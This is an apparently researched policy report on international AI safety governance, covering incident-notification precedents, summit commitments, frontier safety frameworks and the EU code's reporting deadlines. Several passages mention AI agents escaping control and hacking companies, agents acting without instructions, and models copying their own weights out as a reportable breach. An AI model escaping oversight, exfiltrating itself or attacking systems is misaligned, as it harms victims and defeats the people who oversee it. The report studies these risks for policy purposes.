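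The convention lists the facilities and activities it covers, including reactors, nuclear fuel plants and waste storage, but not nuclear weapons. Article 3 says that states "may notify" other accidents, so a state with nuclear weapons can choose whether to report an accident involving them. The five recognized nuclear powers declared that they were ready to give such notice voluntarily, and Egypt noted their declarations when it ratified, according to the IAEA's list of reservations. The Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) confirmed in writing that China would report other accidents that might have radiological effects across borders. The nuclear powers could therefore join without accepting a duty to disclose where their weapons were or what had gone wrong with them.

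Japan informed the IAEA about trouble at the Fukushima plant on the day of the 2011 earthquake. Notification worked less well in autumn 2017, when stations in almost every European country detected ruthenium-106, an artificial radioactive substance not normally present in the air. IRSN (2018), France's institute for radiation safety, judged that the amounts detected posed no health risk but that the original release must have been large, and it set out to find the source. Suspicion fell on the southern Urals, but Russia's state nuclear corporation denied that its plants were responsible. No government reported an accident that would explain the release.

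The wording of the notification trigger may have mattered, since a government could argue that a cloud that was harmless by the time it crossed the border had no safety significance for anyone else. Similarly, California officials found that the hacking of Hugging Face fell below their state's reporting threshold.

### Disease outbreaks, 2005 and 2025

When SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, emerged in southern China in late 2002, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China first reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization in February 2003, about three months after the first cases. Governments had agreed in 1995 to revise the regulations but had made slow progress. After SARS killed nearly 800 people, they finished the revision in two years.

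The revised International Health Regulations of 2005 add a general test to a short list of diseases that governments must always report. A government must notify WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and 24 hours after the assessment to report it. Setting both deadlines avoids a weakness of New York's AI law, whose 72-hour reporting period begins only once the developer has determined that an incident occurred.

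WHO may also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports. It did this on 1 January 2020, after its staff noticed an online statement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and China replied two days later. However, the regulations carry no fines, and a country can suffer for reporting honestly. Dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days of South Africa reporting the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021.

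The 2005 International Health Regulations did not settle who should benefit from shared virus samples. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples around the start of 2007, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments reached a compromise in 2011 that covered only influenza.

The same dispute is now holding up the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding text that WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025. They left the rules for exchanging pathogens and benefits to an annex. Under those rules, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

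Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two rival models for sharing pathogen samples and data. African governments want countries to keep control of their samples and raw data and to bind users by contract from an early stage. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. In December 2025, more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would make benefit-sharing enforceable. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that contracts covering even early research could slow that research and burden small companies. Some developed countries also want anonymous access to genetic sequences, and the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports the objection that nobody could then make users share the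 benefits.

Negotiators missed the original May 2026 target for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. After a round in September, they still had not even agreed on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no finished annex, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are planned from January to March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

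Countries cannot sign or ratify the main agreement until the annex is complete (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Deferring the annex has done much more harm than deferring fixed distances did at sea, where the rest of the agreement operated for decades without them. But tying the agreement to the annex also protects poorer countries, because richer ones would have less reason to concede anything on vaccines if the main text took effect first.

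### An inspection agreement that failed, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1992, Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the ban. That admission and the discovery of an Iraqi program strengthened the case for inspections. From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would require states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to check the declarations, and submit to investigations if another state suspected a violation.

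By spring 2001 the chairman had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. In July the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefense work and commercial secrets. The talks collapsed within weeks. That autumn an unknown sender mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, but the attacks did not revive the protocol. At a conference in December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

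The difficulty was partly technical, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. An inspection that found nothing would therefore prove little, and an innocent company might have trouble explaining an odd sample. Secrecy made matters worse, because inspectors may see things that a government could leave out of a notification. Drug companies feared exposing their production methods, and governments feared exposing their defensive research.

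The protocol's defenders thought that imperfect visits would still deter some cheating, and most of the other governments wanted to continue. They could point to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which inspectors visit private chemical plants with the support of much of the industry. But chemical weapons are easier to inspect for, because a military stockpile requires large amounts of particular substances that inspectors can measure and trace.

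Notification was easier to agree on even for biological weapons. In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly information on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, starting in 1987. In most years since, fewer than half have submitted reports. The agreement was easier to reach partly because members faced few consequences for ignoring it.

### Whether the cases fit AI

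In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like the IAEA. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, replied the following month that the nuclear model would not work for AI. Both sides mainly had in mind an agency with powers to oversee and inspect, which is harder to agree on than a smaller proposal, a way for rival governments to warn each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. In September 2026, US officials announced plans for an incident channel between the two governments. The Incidents at Sea agreement supports the emphasis on habit, because its regular meetings gave officials somewhere to take complaints when relations were at their worst.

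One objection to the comparison is that AI accidents leave few physical signs. Sweden detected Chernobyl without Moscow's help, and European laboratories found the ruthenium cloud although nobody had reported it. The chance of detection discourages concealment, because a government that hides an accident risks exposure within days. The evidence that an AI agent has escaped usually consists of computer logs, which belong to the developer or the victim. Victims sometimes notice, and companies hacked by AI agents disclosed some of the incidents of 2026. But a victim may see the damage without knowing which model caused it, and a near miss inside a developer's own network has no outside victim. A monitoring system that could detect such cases would need access to developers' computers, which would raise the same problems as inspection.

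Ownership also differs, since governments commanded the missiles and warships covered by the agreements of 1963 and 1972, while private companies run the leading AI models. Private ownership need not rule out a treaty, as the nuclear convention covers accidents at private plants too. But reactor operators normally need a government license and must report to a regulator, so their government is likely to hear of an accident quickly. If an AI developer took the full 15 days that California allows for reporting, and Washington had no other source, its warning to foreign governments would be two weeks late, even under a duty to notify them "forthwith".

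States would probably resist reporting rules for military AI, as they did for nuclear weapons in 1986. Making reporting voluntary for military systems might keep the major powers in an agreement, but it would exempt some of the most dangerous accidents from mandatory reporting.

Critics can also object that a warning between governments may come too late to stop an AI agent, which can attack many computers in minutes. By comparison, the fallout from Chernobyl took about two days to reach Sweden, and health officials have up to 72 hours to assess and report an urgent outbreak. A late warning could still help the other side find compromised systems, and it might prevent retaliation, which leaders usually decide on more slowly. The hotline was also meant to prevent retaliation, and in 1967 the United States used it to explain where its ships were going.

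Attribution is probably the most serious difficulty. In 1967 the Soviet Union knew whose fleet it was watching and needed only an explanation. After an AI-driven attack, a government may not know whether a foreign state ordered it, criminals launched it, or an agent acted without instructions. A message that an agent had escaped could prevent a dangerous mistake, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Logs might show whether the message was true, but sharing them would reveal what the model can do and how its developer guards it. The two sides could agree beforehand on a limited set of records to exchange after an incident, as the 1963 annex did for equipment and codes, but they would have to negotiate over secrets as well as equipment.

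## AI summits and international bodies, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments wanted some assurance about the more capable models that would follow. Within a year the White House had collected safety promises from the leading developers, and the United Kingdom had hosted the first AI summit. The hotline and the nuclear convention had followed accidents, but these first agreements on AI testing did not, so most of the pressure to decide came from the date of the next meeting.

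### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust. The companies promised to share more information about risks and to conduct internal and external red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The tests would cover misuse, risks to society and national security concerns such as biological and cyber threats.

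The commitments named no tester, set no dates and created no duty to report incidents. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so no company had to test what it was already selling. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and mentioned an executive order in preparation.

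Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined in 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, all scored at least 60%. Outsiders could not tell whether a low score meant that a company had done little or had published little. The study attributes this to a flaw in the commitments' design, which gave nobody the job of monitoring the companies or informing the public. Vague wording also often made it unclear what a company would have to do to keep its promise.

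### Bletchley and the promise of state-led testing

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. China and other countries signed its general declaration on AI risks. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading Western developers.

In its chair's summary, the UK government reported that this group had agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The session's statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), is much more cautious. Governments recognized an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations happen, but did not specify who would perform them. The tests "should" happen before and after release. Governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances",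 and to share results with countries where a model would be used if they could do so safely. The statement does not require developers to hand over a model, wait for the results or act on them.

This difference allowed the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to announce an agreement on testing without the companies making any commitment they could later be accused of breaking. The UK government also claimed that the understanding was a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their models. That claim has some merit, because the UK launched an AI Safety Institute with its own technical staff at the summit and told it to be ready for the models of 2024.

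The British and American institutes depended on developers' consent for access to models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute such access. Access improved later that year. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and the two institutes published joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

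The Bletchley participants also discussed more ambitious policies and agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France. Unlike many deferred items, these policies had a date for further discussion.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Governments and companies both made promises at the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley signed a declaration and an annex on cooperation between their testing institutes (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). On the second day, ministers from 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this would include agreeing on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, for example by helping someone build a biological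 or chemical weapon.

The companies' promises were more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and names 16 signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). This group was broader than the one that discussed testing at Bletchley, which included no Asian companies.

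Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The company would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

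The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research that governments commissioned after Bletchley, calls promises of this kind "if-then commitments". They are useful when developers and governments disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive. A company that thinks they are decades away can accept strict measures that it never expects to need, and a government that thinks they are close gets a promise that could soon take effect. But these commitments work only if the parties can tell when the condition has been met. The Seoul text therefore states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

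The text leaves most of that judgment to the company, which may continue if it assesses that the remaining risk is below its threshold. Outside evaluators and home governments may contribute "as appropriate". A company can change its approach if it publishes its reasons. It can withhold information if publication would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, but it should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as its government.

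Incidents get much less attention. The signatories promised to work toward sharing information and to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. They did not promise to tell a government when a model caused harm, so the commitments include no contact point or deadline for reporting incidents.

### Who published on time

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the first ten days of that month, though they had almost nine months to prepare. The approaching summit also prompted companies that had not signed in Seoul to join. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added new organizations to the list of signatories on 7 February. In total, four companies joined after Seoul: the chipmaker NVIDIA, the American startup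 Magic, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed that 11 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, though xAI's was still a draft. The list is undated but was made before NVIDIA published its framework. Ten of the 11 were among the original 16 signatories. Of the other nine, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining seven, including the French developer Mistral, had published nothing that METR counted.

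The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger safety promises, judged the original 16 more strictly. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says the group found that six companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part, and six had fallen short. Even so, the group's highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic. A company could publish everything the commitments required and still get a poor grade, because the group found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

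The pressure to publish safety policies mostly ended with the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published one by November 2025. So only one more company had published in the nine months after the deadline. There was no penalty for missing the deadline, and the next summit did not set a new one.

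### How specific the thresholds were

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks then available on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

Most companies defined their capability thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift", meaning significant help to an attacker, without explaining how much help would be meaningful. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for thresholds expressed in numbers. None put a number on how well its safeguards against misuse had to work, for example by setting a maximum share of attempts to bypass them that could succeed. The frameworks did differ in what they left open:

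| Developer | What its framework defined | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | How likely such harm could be before OpenAI found the risk unacceptable |
| xAI | A misuse limit of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | Any limit for loss of control |
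| Meta | Specific catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | What it meant to reduce a risk to "moderate" |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels tied to "heightened risk of severe harm" | The meaning of those words |
| Anthropic | How well safeguards against misuse must work at its third safety level | The same for its fourth level |

OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself shows that thresholds can be more precise than "meaningful uplift", a phrase whose meaning an outsider and the company could dispute. OpenAI's threshold is met if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace continues for several months. An outsider with the right records could check whether this had happened.

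The low scores warrant some caution because Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades, and they scored written promises rather than conduct. Some scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, another assessor, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, which carried out the study, disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

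Their most useful comparison is among the AI companies themselves, not with nuclear plants. A developer that combined the best practices of all 12 companies would score 54%, three times the median. This weakens the claim that stronger promises are impractical, because at least one company has already made each of them. A company might still reply that adopting them all would cost too much if its competitors did not.

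Competition can also weaken the promises directly. Under several frameworks, a company measures a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer. If each company relaxes its safeguards because another has done so, they can all follow their own rules while the total risk grows.

The companies and governments in Seoul did not have to agree on what "intolerable" meant, so the companies could sign quickly and choose their own meaning later. The vagueness mattered more once legislators began to rely on the frameworks in the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives a cautious company a reason to avoid numerical limits, since a regulator can more easily prove that the company exceeded them.

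### Why the US and the UK did not sign in Paris

The frameworks were due at a summit with other priorities. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and used it to announce more than €109 billion in investment. The final declaration acknowledged the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not assess whether the companies had kept them. It also did not contain the shared risk thresholds that ministers had agreed in Seoul to develop.

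According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to identify exactly what the government disagreed with.

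The American reasons are less certain. CSIS reports that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats the objection to the diversity language as widespread speculation. Vice President JD Vance made his general view clear when he told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and criticized countries that wanted burdensome regulation.

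More detail on governance might have satisfied the UK but made the declaration less acceptable to the US, so France could not easily have won both signatures by changing the text in one direction. Donald Trump had also taken office only three weeks before the summit. American officials had helped set the agenda in Seoul under a president who wanted international work on AI safety, but by the time that agenda came due, the deals the US would accept had changed. Deferring an item to a later summit can give it a deadline, but the governments that made the promise may no longer be in power by then.

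### What New Delhi settled, and the next summit

The fourth summit took place in India in February 2026, and this time both the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the declaration. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 87 endorsing countries, including China and Russia, along with the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund.

The declaration's passage on security supports "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. It also recognizes a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use, which it describes as voluntary and non-binding. The declaration does not state who should test a frontier model or when, and does not mention incident reports. Separately, some developers at the summit voluntarily pledged to improve evaluations in more languages and local contexts.

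The governments had little to disagree about. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft dated 10 February that already contained the security passage in its final form, nine days before the summit adopted it. The draft was a revised version, so governments may have disputed the text earlier, but they do not seem to have made any late concessions on testing to meet the deadline.

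The UK's support for the New Delhi text also casts some doubt on its explanation for not signing in Paris. It had complained that the Paris text had too little substance on governance and security, but the Indian text has hardly more on either. The UK may have lowered its expectations over the year, or it may have had unstated reasons in Paris. Including the United States and China in one text had some value because it kept both in the series of summits, but this was possible partly because the text required nothing of either.

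The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations. The published plans do not include an agreement on testing or incidents, though the second priority could cover both.

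Switzerland also wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). These could correct a weakness of the summits, since each host has chosen its own theme and no permanent staff follows up on earlier promises. Swissinfo (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva, in 2028.

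### The network of testing institutes

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the Seoul annex on cooperation between institutes, outlasted the plan for shared thresholds. It led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

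The members have tested models together to see whether different institutes get the same results. In a 2024 pilot, they tested an open-weight model from Meta on academic knowledge, tasks in several languages, and whether it invented facts not found in a given text. In a second exercise, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English and that automated grading still needed human checks.

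A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability. The testers learned that they had to read the full record of an agent's steps as well as its final result. An agent that fails to commit fraud may have refused, or it may have tried and made a mistake, and only a refusal is evidence that its safeguards work. Small choices in the setup, such as how many attempts an agent gets, could also change the results.

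If two institutes can get different results from the same model, a law that requires a model to "pass" a test will invite disputes about whose test counts. Shared methods would reduce such disputes and might spare developers from repeating similar tests in every country. But the exercises mainly used models that anyone could download, so they did not address the hardest question, access to unreleased models. The network cannot demand that access or delay a release.

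In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. The new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, and it describes the members' joint work reasonably well, since most of it concerns measurement methods.

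### Reporting through the OECD, the G7 and the United Nations

Most work on incidents has taken place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 2024 it proposed a common definition of an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It uses a separate term, AI hazard, for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss counts as a hazard, so a government that adopts only the definition of an incident will not receive reports of near misses.

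In February 2025 the organization published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Reports that follow the framework must include seven of them, but governments can decide whether to use it. The framework does not specify who receives a report, how quickly it must be filed or what the penalty is for failing to report. Its value would come from consistent records, which would let officials tell whether the same failure had occurred in, for example, both California and the EU. Without laws that require reports, there would be few records to compare.

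In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies, issued a code of conduct that asks developers of advanced AI to test their systems before and after release and to work toward sharing and reporting incidents. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework does not collect incident reports. The questionnaire makes companies' practices easier to compare, but neither the G7 nor the OECD can compel a company to answer or punish it for a misleading reply.

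The United Nations has the broadest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel summarizes research in reports that do not prescribe policy. It has no right to inspect a model or obtain a developer's logs, so it depends largely on what companies and researchers make public.

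The first Global Dialogue opened in July 2026 in Geneva, where the Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, called for a process that would put people at the center, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Dialogue is one of the few places where countries without a leading developer or a seat in the institutes' network can object when another country's AI system harms them, but it cannot make the developer's government respond.

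### The American-led compacts

While these bodies worked on common methods, the United States promoted its own agreements with friendly governments and with companies. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, launched in December 2025, covers AI supply chains, from minerals and chips to data centers. It calls trustworthy systems essential to security and supports cooperation to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". This wording could include theft by a foreign power, but the declaration does not call for model evaluations or incident reporting.

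The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* favors "pro-innovation regulation", joint research and investment across borders. It mentions testing once, where the parties say they want builders and startups to be free to test, develop and sell AI. It does not address outside checks on frontier models.

The US Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* is a pledge form with a blank space for the signatory's name. Signatories make a voluntary commitment to invest in training workers for jobs that use AI. The compact endorses "risk-based approaches" to using AI in different sectors but does not require signatories to measure risk or warn anyone about failures. A government that signed every agreement open to it among the three would still not have to share test results with its partners or notify them of accidents.

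## The European code of practice and its reporting clocks, 2024 to 2026

### Why the details went into a code

Unlike the voluntary summit promises, the European Union's AI Act is law. It entered into force in August 2024. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

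Article 55 does not specify how many days "without undue delay" allows, what a report must contain, or whether anyone outside the company has to run the tests. Legislators left these questions to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. A developer that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the law. If no adequate code had existed by 2 August 2025, when the duties began, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Developers who hoped to avoid detailed rules therefore had little to gain if the talks failed.

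Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups contributed, according to ActuIA's *AI Act*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists three chairs and six vice-chairs for its safety and security chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025.

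### Two items in the drafts

External evaluation was the more contested of the two items. The first draft called for independent experts to test the most advanced models before release. The third draft required an outside assessment unless the developer could show that the model was sufficiently safe. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* lists "burdensome" external risk assessments among technology industry bodies' main complaints, along with copyright and transparency. The drafters discussed dropping mandatory external assessment, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the final version kept it.

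It is unclear whose argument saved it. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act pressed the Commission not to let the code weaken the law. But one of them, Brando Benifei, claimed success mainly on fundamental rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

Incident reporting caused less public argument. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped numerical performance indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Companies may have objected less because the AI Act already required them to report. The drafters could also take most of their deadlines from Article 73 of the Act, where legislators had already accepted them for high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants.

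### Whether the missed date changed the text

The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, about a month late, and the final code missed its statutory deadline by ten weeks. The Trump administration objected to the code in the spring. In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years, but the Commission refused.

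The July version was shorter than the March draft. It had ten commitments for models with systemic risk, down from 16, partly because the drafters merged some of them. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* found that the final code gave less detail on how to assess systemic risk and relied more on general principles.

But the delay probably did not cause most of this. The drafters had been simplifying the code since at least March, and both external evaluation and incident reporting stayed in it through the extra weeks. Missing the May deadline also had no legal consequence. The companies' duties and the Commission's right to write its own rules did not begin until 2 August, 23 days after the drafters finished. Companies had little time to prepare, though the Commission could not enforce the duties for another year. For models already on the market,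 it must wait until August 2027.

### What a company must report, and when

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms listed in the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, not the general-purpose models inside them. The code uses the same list of harms for models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including when a model copies its own weights (the parameters that make it work) to an outside computer.

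| Harm | Code, for models with systemic risk | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement affecting people in several countries | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

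These are the code's deadlines for a first report, barring exceptional circumstances. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. For a cyberattack, the code allows five days, which is longer than New York's 72 hours but shorter than California's 15 days.

The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The root-cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, can come later. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, the company must send an update every four weeks while the incident continues and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

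The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so, like the state deadlines, it does not help with an incident that nobody has noticed. The code tries to reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents. Companies need to mention a near miss only if it seems connected to an incident they must report.

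The code's confidentiality terms favor the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the official text, provides that the AI Office will handle the information it receives in line with Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential information. Reporting an incident is also "not an admission of wrongdoing". This protects companies less than the safe harbors GovAI proposed, because it does not stop the Commission from investigating reported conduct. The law firm commentary *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, leaves open whether the non-admission principle will hold in practice. The code does not promise the public even the anonymized yearly summaries that California plans to publish.

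### When a company needs an outside evaluator

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. The company chooses the evaluators.

The first applies when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already passed a full assessment or that was on the market before the code appeared. The company must know the older model well, and the new one must not score higher on relevant benchmarks. This mostly helps companies releasing minor updates. A frontier developer can seldom use it for a new flagship model, because such models are usually meant to be more capable. The company makes the comparison itself, and a benchmark may miss a dangerous new ability.

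The second exception applies when a company has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. The company may then go ahead without one, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In a young industry with few evaluators, this exception keeps a shortage from blocking every release. It could also reward a company for setting terms that no good evaluator would accept, so its effect depends on how closely the AI Office examines the search.

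Outsiders are supposed to keep testing a model after its release. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model so that they can look for risks the company missed.

The AI Office also receives a Model Report on the company's risk assessment and safeguards. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from a Dutch organization for responsible AI, notes that the company must submit this report before putting the model on the market. The company does not have to wait for approval.

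### Who signed, and why some did not

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amazon, IBM and Cohere also signed in summer 2025. No Chinese developer appeared on the first list, although Zhipu.ai and two other Chinese companies had joined the Seoul commitments.

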